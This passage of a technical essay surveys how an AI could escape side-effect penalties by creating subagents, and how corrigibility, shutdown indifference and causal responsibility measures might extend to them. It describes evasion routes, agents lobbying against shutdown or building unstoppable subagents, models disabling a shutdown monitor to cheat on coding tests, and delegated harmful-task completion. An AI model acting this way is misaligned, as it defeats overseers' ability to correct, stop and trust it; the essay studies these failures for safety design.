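Longer lists can make this formula's penalty too small. Adding twenty independent coin tosses to the list makes each combination of facts about a million times less likely, so the penalty for the same deletion drops below one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that softer versions of the maximum could also work. Armstrong's later post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes the penalty as a difference in the expected values of many variables. If the designer compares the variables one at a time, the coin tosses don't affect the penalty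 and the accounts still contribute 0.39.

Under the inaction baseline, this penalty fully prevents the creator from using a subagent to escape it. The baseline is the world in which the creator never ran, which the creator can't change, and the subagent's effects count whether or not it takes orders. The effects of many subagents also add up, since none of them would exist in the baseline world. Under the stepwise baseline, this penalty fails like any other, because when the creator does nothing, the two worlds being compared are identical.

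One drawback is that the penalty does not limit power. A subagent can walk into the teleporter alcove, or acquire any other ability, without changing a listed fact. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that a sufficiently powerful AI could hold every listed fact at any value it chose, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful.

The designer also has to choose facts that people care about. Naiff and Goel give the example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If the penalty measured displaced mass, killing everyone alive would count as trivial by comparison.

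It may also be impossible to do anything useful under such a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein pointed out that people would report and discuss anything an AI visibly did, which could influence economic policy or the future of AI. They proposed exempting the AI's output message from the penalty by comparing a world in which the AI sent the message with one in which a random process happened to send the same message. They warned that the message itself could still be dangerous. If it is the source code of a subagent and somebody runs it, the subagent exists in both worlds and its effects cancel out, so the AI can again avoid the penalty by acting through a subagent.

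### How far the baseline is to blame

When Armstrong first asked which penalties a subagent could defeat, Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the paper on relative reachability, wondered whether the stepwise baseline was the only cause. She correctly predicted that the twenty billion questions penalty would fail under the stepwise baseline. She also expected the attainable utility penalty to be safe under the inaction baseline, but this is true only when the penalty counts losses of power. A penalty on gains can still be mostly evaded under either baseline, so changing the baseline is necessary but not sufficient to fix attainable utility preservation.

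The change also brings back offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline. Naiff and Goel note that some offsetting is welcome, such as when a robot closes a door it opened. But undoing something from long ago can do harm, because people may have made plans around it. Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent compares a plan lasting a fixed number of steps with inaction over the same steps. This limits offsetting to a short window, but they point out that the comparison leaves out effects that occur after the window closes. A creator could therefore program its subagent to wait until the next window, when the subagent would already be part of the baseline.

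### Adding the subagent's power

A designer who wants to limit power, and not only its use, can add the subagent's attainable utility to the penalty. Let $V_S(s)$ be the most auxiliary reward the subagent could obtain from state $s$ if it pursued that reward, and $V(s')$ the creator's attainable utility in the baseline state. The extra term for gains in power is

$$D_S(s) = \max\big(0,\; V_S(s) - V(s')\big).$$

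In Armstrong's grid, the creator now gets a penalty of 0.47 when its subagent passes just above the red button, so it can no longer send the subagent down the short corridor without a penalty.

Two robots may be able to do together what neither can do alone, such as pressing a button that needs both their weights. A joint penalty covers this case by charging the creator for $P_{\text{pair}}$, the excess power of the two robots if both pursue the auxiliary reward:

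$$D_{\text{joint}} = \max(0,\; P_{\text{pair}}).$$

The joint penalty also penalizes creating a subagent that obeys slowly. If the subagent is three moves from the red button but is committed to taking eight turns, the creator's attainable utility stays at 0.43. The pair's attainable utility is $0.9^3$, or 0.73, because it is calculated over every policy the subagent might follow, including walking straight to the button. The penalty is the difference, 0.30. The formula needs no joint term for losses, because Armstrong's proof already covers them.

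Joint penalties are expensive to calculate. A creator and four subagents with ten possible actions each have 100,000 combinations of actions at every step.

Armstrong's more basic objection is that both formulas require the designer to say in advance what counts as a subagent and which policies it could follow. But a subagent may have no recognizable choice of policies. It could be a brainless machine that only travels in a straight line, or a boulder that the creator has set rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask how much reward the boulder could obtain if it decided to turn south. Armstrong then asked how a hard-wired robot differs from the boulder, since the laws of physics keep both off the button, the boulder through its momentum and the robot through its program.

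If the designer counts only what the robot can physically do with its program fixed, there is one policy to consider and the joint penalty reduces to the creator's own. If the designer counts every program the creator might have installed, the robot has plenty of power. But by that rule the boulder has power too, because the creator might have pushed it in another direction.

### Charging for creation

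Penalizing the creation of a subagent removes the need to work out what the subagent could do. In the grid with the one-way door, a creator that builds a subagent in five turns earns 0.18 more than one that walks, so a flat penalty above 0.18 for building would make the creator walk. Without the door, walking always incurs a penalty, and a flat penalty for building above the 0.23 that the subagent earns would leave the task undone.

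A flat penalty for each subagent is the same whether the subagent reads invoices or deletes machines. It also changes how the creator divides up the work. In the cloud case, a system penalized for each launch could avoid three of the four penalties by giving one subagent all four jobs and all the permissions they require, or avoid all four by writing scripts instead.

In the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna proposed making the penalty depend on the subagent's effects. The designer keeps the stepwise baseline, simulates both futures with the creator idle, and adds an auxiliary reward for reaching any state other than the starting one. The grid stays as it is unless there is a subagent, which eventually moves something, and the creator is then penalized for having built it. Armstrong objected that this would require identifying subagents, which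 he thought might be impossible. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to recognize the starting state.

That answers the objection in a grid where nothing else moves. In a data centre, the state changes constantly with or without a subagent, so the designer would need more selective rewards. Armstrong also pointed out that a penalty for creation only works if it exceeds the penalty for the alternatives. Designers set the penalty weight to let the agent act, and creating a subagent that can control its effects precisely may still be the way to complete the task with the lowest penalty.

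Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does treat creation explicitly, as part of a design for AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. Launching a subagent is a separate action called "spawn", the description of every running subagent is part of the state, and a version of attainable utility preservation applies to every action, including spawn. With $k$ auxiliary utilities $u_i$, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

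$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big| \mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i] \big|,$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the system's beliefs about the state before and after the step. One of the utilities might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't.

Despite its name, this penalty measures changes in the expected state of the world, not in what the agent could attain. It also compares each step with a baseline of no change. If a subagent disabled the off switch while its creator waited, the creator's penalty would therefore increase, whereas the usual stepwise comparison would miss the subagent's action. The penalty would also increase if a person disabled the switch. In addition to the penalty, Nayebi requires every subagent to inherit its creator's values.

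An explicit spawn action works when subagents are created through a command the designer controls, as when a coding system launches a helper. But a robot can bolt parts together, or a model can write a program and schedule it to run later, without using that command. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, warned that penalties for manipulating people have a similar weakness, because an agent with enough to gain will search for loopholes. Holtman instead adjusted the reward so that the agent would gain nothing from manipulation, but still listed subagents without a stop button as a remaining concern.

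### What counts as an agent

Joint penalties and creation penalties both need a test for whether something is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

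They illustrate the test with a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Heading right finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and heading left with probability 0.30. An experimenter now puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse switches to heading left, it has adapted. The experimenter then stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the cheese's location, it had been adapting in order to reach the cheese.

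Armstrong's boulder fails this test because it would roll over the blue button even if the button were disconnected and did nothing. A robot hard-wired to walk to the same square also fails.

The result changes if the test includes the process that produced the system. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermostat connected to a heater that has started to cool the room. The thermostat keeps operating the same way, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, most systems trained by reinforcement learning have policies that stay fixed once training ends, so they are agents only when considered together with their training process.

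By this reasoning, the hard-wired robot and its creator together form an agent, and so do the boulder and whoever pushed it. The definition therefore supports Armstrong's suspicion that the robot and the boulder are not deeply different. It also suggests treating what either does as the creator's own act, since only the creator would have adapted.

This definition is little help in designing a penalty for creating agents. The creator in Armstrong's grid fixes the subagent's program early and makes it hard to change, so by this definition it has not created an agent and would not be penalized. The penalty would apply to subagents that can take in new information. It would cover a language model that changes its plan on learning that a command deletes files instead of archiving them, but not the thirty-day script. The creator would therefore have a reason to prefer the script, even though the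 script can't detect that it is about to delete the only copy of a customer's accounts.

The test is also hard to run. The experimenter must be able to change the consequences of the system's actions in ways that alter its best policy, and the system must have a chance to respond. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally. Without those assumptions, it can produce false positives. A creator deciding whether to build a system would have to predict the results of these experiments before the system existed.

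### Charging for what others do

A designer could penalize the creator for everything that happens differently because of it, which would remove the need to identify subagents. But people also react to what an AI does, so the penalty would cover the effects of their choices too. Turner calls an agent clingy if it stops other people from having certain effects as well as avoiding those effects itself. For example, if an AI moves a vase to where a person can reach it, and would be penalized if the person chose to break it, the AI has a reason to restrain the person.

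Turner tried to solve this by simulating how other agents would respond and not penalizing the AI for their choices. The AI then had no reason to interfere with people, but it could escape the penalty by threatening or manipulating someone into acting for it. Turner suspected that this trade-off was fundamental, and saw no way, without a value judgement, to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it freely.

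Subagents make such an exemption much easier to abuse, because a creator that writes another system's program doesn't need to threaten it. Exempting only humans would prevent this, but the AI could still use persuasion, which Naiff and Goel describe as another form of the same escape. Without any exemption, the AI in the cloud case would be penalized for whatever the firm did with the money it saved.

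A commenter on Armstrong's results compared the problem to judging whether parents are responsible when their child breaks a vase while walking around. The answer depends on the child's age and much else, so the commenter expected a robust penalty to need a lot of detail about its particular environment. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was "a red herring in impact measurement".

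Turner's reply is reasonable for a penalty that works by keeping an agent weak, since such a penalty doesn't need to trace which agent caused which damage. But the designer still has to know whose power to measure, which is a question about responsibility. For example, if the creator sits silently in a box inside a powerful machine, the designer has to decide whether the machine's power counts as the creator's.

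### Recent versions of the penalty

Work since 2025 has mostly extended attainable utility preservation in other directions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline, partly because an agent then incurs no penalty for doing nothing. A creator with a running subagent exploits that property. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* limits harm to the recipient of the AI's care instead of measuring the agent's own options, and lets the AI pursue its own objective only within that limit. A designer would still have to make sure that the limit covered harm done through a subagent.

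The penalty that Overman and Bayati proposed in May 2026 has no separate term for subagents. Its scores come from overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, and it compares each proposed action with a cautious default. After each step, the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes according to

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Their guarantee that harm will stay near the target depends on a condition: if the weight is high enough for long enough, average harm must fall to a safe level.

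A running subagent can break this condition. Suppose it causes a harm of 1 at every step, the target is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.1. The weight then rises by 0.095 per step, and the creator soon chooses only the default action. If that action is to do nothing, the subagent keeps causing harm however high the weight gets.

The method lets designers penalize the creation of subagents without defining what a subagent is, because an overseer can use any scoring rule. One such rule could be a model that penalizes risky launches. The model would have to score each subagent based on the proposal to launch it, before the subagent has done anything.

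## Requiring created agents to inherit the creator's limits

A designer can restrict which subagents an AI builds instead of attributing their effects to it. The usual restriction is that if people can shut down and correct the creator, they should also be able to shut down and correct anything it creates.

An agent that accepts this kind of correction is corrigible. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and set four minimum conditions. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, and tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new systems, so it may create another agent only if that agent is corrigible too. Without this last condition, the manager in the cloud case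 could switch off the first system and the fourth would keep deleting machines.

Soares and colleagues doubted that penalizing an agent for building other agents without shutdown buttons would work, because the penalized agent would search for loopholes. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent that had no reason to avoid shutdown.

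### Why indifference to shutdown does not pass to subagents

Utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's, tries to remove that reason. Let $U_N$ score the agent's normal work and $U_S$ score how well it shuts down. The agent takes an action $a$, then learns whether anyone has pressed the button. Its overall score is $U_N$ if nobody has, and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody has, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

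The adjustment $f(a)$ makes both outcomes worth the same to the agent, so the agent won't give up any utility to prevent or cause the press.

The agent also won't give up any utility to keep its subagents stoppable. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the project is worth 99 if the agent takes the time to make the machinery halt on command, and 100 if it doesn't. If somebody presses the button, machinery that halts scores 0 under $U_S$ and machinery that keeps going scores −1,000. The adjustments add 99 and 1,100 to these scores, bringing them back to 99 and 100. The agent therefore prefers the unstoppable machinery whether or not anyone presses the button, and builds it. Soares and colleagues proved that the same thing happens however little the agent gains by skipping the work and however bad the result.

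They also saw a conflict between requiring obedient subagents and letting the agent otherwise pursue its normal goal, because someone has to decide how much of that goal it should sacrifice. Requiring unlimited sacrifice is a poor answer, since the agent might then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Some later work, such as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), avoids the question by considering only how an agent treats shutdown requests and setting aside the repair and preservation of safety measures.

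### A car factory with two kinds of subagent

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated the choice between a stoppable and an unstoppable subagent. An agent runs a factory that makes ten cars per step. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. They press the button after the sixth step unless the agent lobbies them to change the timing, and the agent makes one fewer car in each step it lobbies. An agent with no correction lobbies them to press the button later.

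Holtman's correction is a form of utility indifference. It compensates the agent for the petrol income it loses when people press the button, which removes its reason to lobby. As a side effect, the agent plans roughly as if nobody will ever press the button.

At the third step, the agent can pause production to build a second line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. One type of subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal, while the other, which costs the same, never stops. Holtman compared four designs for the main agent.

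| Design of the main agent | Subagent it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full correction | Either | No |
| Full correction plus a penalty | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the correction | Stoppable | A little |

The uncorrected agent avoids the unstoppable line because it foresees that the line will make it lose 20 per step after the button press. The fully corrected agent ignores that loss, so it is indifferent between the two types.

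The third design adds a penalty of 10,000 in any state from which an agent following the post-button rewards could not earn at least 5. Once the unstoppable second line exists, an agent can't earn that much, because the main line earns at most 10 per step from electric cars and the second line loses 20. The fourth design instead weakens the correction, so that some of the later loss affects the agent's plans. This makes the agent choose the stoppable subagent, but it also restores a weak incentive to lobby. In the simulation, the agent lobbied for two steps and delayed the button press by two steps.

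The penalty in the third design works only if the harm lowers the post-button rewards. Those rewards depend on the number of finished cars, so the agent has no reason to avoid building an unstoppable subagent that makes petrol engines. To meet the requirement for all subagents, Holtman assumed that an agent unsure of its future plans would usually want to keep control of what it built. Armstrong's grid is a counterexample because the creator does better by giving up control when there is a penalty on gaining power.

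It can also be unclear what stopping a subagent's work involves. Holtman imagined the agent subsidizing a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. After the button press, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is not obvious that the agent should disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

Holtman also tested whether an agent would replace itself with a successor that lacked the correction. A fully corrected agent refused an offer of four free petrol cars to do this but accepted six, and the successor then lobbied. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the agent held out until the offer reached 5,006 cars. As with an "at all costs" requirement, a still higher penalty may lead the agent to divert resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites.

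### Recursive corrigibility

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first released in October 2025 and revised in August 2026) offers a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if updates sent through designated channels never changed its goal. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives the agent a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals, so the requirement extends to subagents of subagents.

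The basic transformation first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that it has no need to spend anything on preventing them. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ if the agent in fact accepts:

$$R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a \text{ while refusing updates}) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}(\text{accepts}).$$

Here $Q_G$ is the value of the action under the original goal $G$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 otherwise. The agent considers only this immediate reward. It gains nothing by blocking an update, because the reward is already calculated as if no update gets through.

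Hudson extends the free refusal to updates aimed at subagents and successors. Suppose the first system in the cloud case can launch either of two versions of the fourth. One obeys stop commands and is worth 9 because the manager might stop it. The other ignores them and is worth 10. If the first system could refuse stop commands on the subagent's behalf, the obedient version would also be worth 10. Hudson then subtracts a penalty from the value of any action in the set $\mathcal{A}_{NRC}$, which contains the actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals. The penalty has to exceed the gap between the best and worst action values. If these range from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 reduces the value of launching the disobedient version to −1, below every permitted action.

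Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and loses no performance before anyone requests an update. The performance comparison uses the goal with the penalty already included, so it does not count whatever the creator gives up by not building a useful but incorrigible subagent.

The proof also assumes that the designer knows which actions belong to $\mathcal{A}_{NRC}$. Hudson does not fully define creating an agent, which is also a problem for creation penalties. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests counting actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This would miss the cloud case, where the first system trained nothing and only gave instructions to existing models.

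An incomplete list may do less damage here than under the penalty that Soares and colleagues criticized, because the creator no longer benefits when a subagent resists updates. But if the list omits an incorrigible design, the creator is at best indifferent to that design, like Holtman's fully corrected agent, and will choose it if it takes slightly fewer resources.

Hudson's three experiments tested only the basic transformation, and none involved creating another agent. In one, language models could disable a monitor that would shut them down for cheating on coding tests. They disabled it 73% of the time when told simply to pass the tests, and 1% of the time when given the transformed goal.

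### Copying the creator's values

Nayebi requires every subagent to inherit five goals. In order of priority, they are to defer to humans, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, limit impact and complete the task. The spawn command copies these goals automatically, so Nayebi's theorem assumes that the creator passes them on and does not show that it would choose to.

The theorem limits the probability that, within $T$ steps, the assistant acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The limit is proportional to the errors in the assistant's learned goals and planning, multiplied by

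$$1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem also requires the safety margin for each of three failures to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step.

These conditions are very restrictive. If the low-impact goal has weight $w$, its margin is less than $w$. The three goals ranked above it have larger weights, so $B_{\max}$ is more than $4w$. The condition can then hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, which requires $\gamma < 1/9$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the assistant gives an event five steps away a hundred-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one, although most of a subagent's effects come later. The multiplier for ten steps is about 1.1 billion, so the guarantee is meaningful only if the errors are tiny. Nayebi notes that a discount factor of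 1/2 or more would require clipping rewards to get a tighter bound, but the ranking of the goals makes this necessary at much lower values.

Copying also fails if someone later overwrites the subagent's values. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules. One could write an agent that misbehaves only if some other program finishes running, and no procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a subagent programmed to misbehave only after those steps would pass.

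### Identical models in different roles

A subagent can also behave differently from its creator when both are the same model. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, tested six language models on 49 harmful tasks, first with each model alone and then with two copies of it, one of which could delegate to the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 31% of the tasks alone and 78% as a pair. The rate rose for four of the six models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 20% to 4%, mainly because the delegating copy refused more often.

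Part of the increase may have come from pressure, since the delegating copies had instructions that stressed deadlines or high stakes and the models acting alone did not. But GPT-5's results suggest that splitting up the task also contributed. The delegating copy passed on a clearly harmful request in only 2% of tasks, yet the second copy fully carried out 37%. The second copy saw only the instruction it received, not the original request, so it had less reason to refuse.

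The creator's limits can also get lost in the instructions it gives a subagent. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rule against deleting files outside one folder can turn into a request to clean up irrelevant files. The paper proposes storing each rule as a signed record that subagents inherit and cannot alter, and checking every critical action against it before the action takes place. The rule then holds even if the subagent forgets it or disagrees with it, provided that every critical action goes through the check and the check correctly predicts what the action will do.

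### Harm that a stop command does not prevent

If inheritance works, people can stop a subagent as well as its creator, provided they have a way to reach it. Holtman's stoppable subagent gets its stop signal from the main agent, so it would keep running if the main agent had already shut down. Soares and colleagues' requirement is stronger because the subagent itself has to obey shutdown commands. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into an agent's context partway through a task and records the response, but a test of inheritance would also have to check whether the agent's subagents stopped.

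Corrigibility also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. The fourth system in the cloud case could have been perfectly corrigible and still have deleted the customer's accounts before the manager knew of the problem. Hudson acknowledges that serious damage may occur before anyone requests an update, and suggests combining corrigibility with incentives for caution, such as attainable utility preservation. The designer then has to make sure the creator can't escape those incentives by building a subagent.

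Even a watchful manager may see no reason to intervene if each subagent's work looks acceptable. Suppose a firm keeps a copy of its accounts in each of three data centres, and the first system assigns a subagent to each centre to remove duplicates. Each subagent finds that two other copies exist and deletes its own, leaving none. All three subagents would have stopped on command, and any one of the deletions would have been harmless by itself. Giving each subagent its own side-effect penalty might not help, because if they act at the same moment, each compares its deletion with a world where the other two copies survive.

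Failures to obey can accumulate in the same way. If each of 100 subagents has an independent 1% chance of ignoring a stop command, there is a 63% chance that at least one will ignore it. Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, so cases where many ignore the command at once may be more common.

A shared record could prevent the loss of the accounts. Li and colleagues' scheme keeps one current state for the whole system, including any remaining budgets, and checks each critical action against it. If someone had written a rule that at least one copy must remain, and the system updated the record after each deletion, the scheme would allow the first two deletions and block the third.

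## Measuring the creator's share of responsibility by causation

The firm with three copies of its accounts would have lost them only because all three subagents acted. The system that launched the subagents deleted nothing, but none of them would have run without it. Causation researchers have developed ways to decide which of these four systems caused the loss and to quantify each one's responsibility. The same creator's responsibility can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on the measure.

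### Causal models and backup causes

A structural causal model describes a situation as a list of variables with an equation for each. Background conditions that the model doesn't explain, called the context, fix the starting values. To find out what would have happened otherwise, an investigator replaces one equation with a chosen value and solves the rest again.

Suppose the first system in the cloud case launches two cleaners with the same thirty-day rule. Cleaner A runs at noon and deletes the customer's machine. Cleaner B runs five minutes later and finds the machine gone. Let $L$ be 1 if the system launches the cleaners, $A$ and $B$ be 1 if each cleaner runs, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ be 1 if each deletes the machine. Then

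$$A = L, \quad B = L, \quad D_A = A, \quad D_B = B \wedge \neg D_A, \quad \text{Loss} = D_A \vee D_B.$$

Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, under which an act is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. Cleaner A deleted the machine, yet its act fails this test because B would have deleted the machine five minutes later.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with such cases by applying the but-for test while controlling other parts of the model. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if both happened and there is a set $W$ of other variables, with actual values $w$, such that

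$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\; \neg\varphi$$

for some alternative value $x'$. In words, the outcome disappears if the investigator changes $X$ and freezes $W$ as it really was. $X$ can be a group of variables, but it must not contain any that the test could do without.

To test cleaner A, the investigator freezes $D_B$ at 0, since B deleted nothing, and stops A from running. The accounts survive, so A is a cause. Stopping B makes no difference, whatever else the investigator freezes, so B is not a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the Halpern-Pearl approach with the NESS test, a legal remedy for the same problem that defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result.

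The launch passes the but-for test, because neither cleaner would have run without it. Halpern proves that every but-for cause of this kind also counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition. So a creator can't escape responsibility by launching redundant subagents. If both cleaners delete the machine at the same time, each is only part of a cause, but the launch is a cause by itself.

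Under some other theories, the launch would not count as a cause. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed following one causal path at a time and holding everything off that path fixed. Along the path through A, the investigator would hold B's simultaneous deletion fixed, so the accounts would be lost with or without the launch. The path through B gives the same result.

### Degree of responsibility

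Causation is all or nothing, but people often regard one cause as more responsible than another. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference by how close an act came to being decisive. They use the original version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets the investigator change other variables as well as freeze them. If an act is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

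$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables the investigator must change before the outcome depends on the act. If the act is not a cause, its degree is 0.

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was decisive, but if five voters had switched, Mr B would have won by 6 to 5 and each of his remaining votes would have been decisive. So $k = 5$, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result had been 6 to 5, each of Mr B's voters would have had a degree of 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

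Now suppose that the voters are subagents and one creator programmed all eleven to choose Mr B. If it had programmed them to choose Mr G, Mr B would have lost, so the creator's single act has a degree of responsibility of 1. Each voter's degree is still 1/6, because its vote becomes decisive only when five others change. With 1,001 voters, each voter's degree would fall to 1/501, while the creator's would still be 1.

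The voters' figure is correct only if the investigator may change votes but not the creator's program. The definition as written also allows changing the program, and it doesn't count freezing a variable at its actual value as a change. The investigator can then switch the program to Mr G while freezing five votes for Mr B. Five other voters follow the program, and the one remaining vote decides the election. Switching the program is the only change needed, so each voter's degree of responsibility rises to 1/2. The creator's degree is 1 either way.

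In the example of the two cleaners, A's degree of responsibility also depends on modelling choices. It is 1 if the investigator may freeze $D_B$ at 0 when A doesn't run, which means imagining that B runs, finds the machine and fails to delete it. An investigator who rules this out as unreasonable has to stop B instead. That counts as one change, so A's degree falls to 1/2.

These degrees needn't add up to 1. When the creator has a degree of 1 and each of its eleven voters has 1/6, the total is 2.83, so the creator's degree doesn't fall as others join in. One drawback is that the measure doesn't reflect how many others were equally necessary. A lone voter who wins an election by 1 to 0 and a voter on the winning side of a 100 to 99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second could fairly say that 99 other people voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this and mention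 work on another definition, based on the Shapley value, to separate the two cases.

### Agents that react to one another

Unlike the voters in these examples, subagents act over many steps and adjust to what they see. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies causation in a standard model of this situation, in which several agents act over time and each sees only part of what is happening. An agent's information state is the information its policy uses to choose an action.

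They require a definition of causation to have two properties. The first, counterfactual eligibility, allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined world. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Preventing the death would take two changes, because an assassin who skipped the first chance would use the second. Under the but-for test, the cause of death is the poisoning together with the assassin's later decision not to poison the water again. Counterfactual eligibility excludes that later decision, because the assassin would have had different information if the water had been clean.

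The second property is minimality, which applies to the cause and the accompanying conditions together. For example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because the victim would have survived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But changing the assassin's choice alone would also have saved the victim, so the combination of the two choices is not minimal.

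Without this requirement, when a subagent gets around a safeguard, responsibility shifts to whoever installed the safeguard. If a firm locked one of two folders and a subagent therefore deleted the other, the firm's choice of which folder to lock would count as a cause of the loss.

To see how often existing definitions break these rules, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for a series of prizes and the team with the higher total bid wins each prize. They analysed 250 games that a team of two agents failed to win, with hands of four to eight cards. With six cards each, the agents took 12 actions per game. In at least half of those games, Halpern's definition wrongly included two or more actions in causes, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more. Halpern's definition also produced four or more causes that violated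 minimality, in games that mostly had at least 13 causes. Correcting the errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

They also proposed a new family of measures. Chockler and Halpern's measure, adapted to agents who act many times, uses only the cause that gives an agent its highest score. The new measures take a weighted average over all the causes $c$:

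$$\frac{\sum_c b_c \, m_c / k_c}{\sum_c b_c}.$$

Here $m_c$ is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause, $b_c$ is a weight, and $k_c$ is the number of actions that would have to change, excluding the agent's own actions among the accompanying conditions. This exclusion stops an agent from lowering its responsibility by adding actions that would need changing. Under the earlier measure, the assassin who would have tried again has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and one who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. Under the new measures, both have a degree of 1.

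The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In one five-card game, all four players always bid the value of the prize and nobody scored. Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 sets of changes that would have won the game for the two agents. As they took more of this information into account, the larger share of responsibility moved from one agent to the other.

The exception also covers only the agent's own actions, so a creator can evade it by giving the second attempt to a subagent. Suppose the first system in the cloud case launches a standby subagent, told to delete a machine in an hour if it is still there, and then deletes the machine itself. If investigators look only at what happened after the launch, saving the machine would take one change by the creator and one by the standby, so the creator's degree is 1/2. Including the launch adds a second cause, in which every necessary change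 is the creator's own, so its degree is 1. An equally weighted average of the two is 3/4. The creator would have had a degree of 1 if it had planned to make the second attempt itself.

### Splitting an effect among the agents it passes through

A later method measures how much of an action's effect passes through each other agent. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, begin with the total effect of changing one action, then split it by replaying events with some parts held fixed. Let $y$ be the actual outcome and $Y_{a'}$ the outcome if the agent had taken action $a'$ instead. Let $Y_I$ be the outcome if the original action stayed in place but every agent afterwards behaved as it would have behaved after $a'$. Then

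$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{a'}] - y = \big(\mathbb{E}[Y_I] - y\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{a'}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_I]\big).$$

The first bracket is the part of the effect that passes through the agents' later behaviour, and the second is the part that passes through the state of the world.

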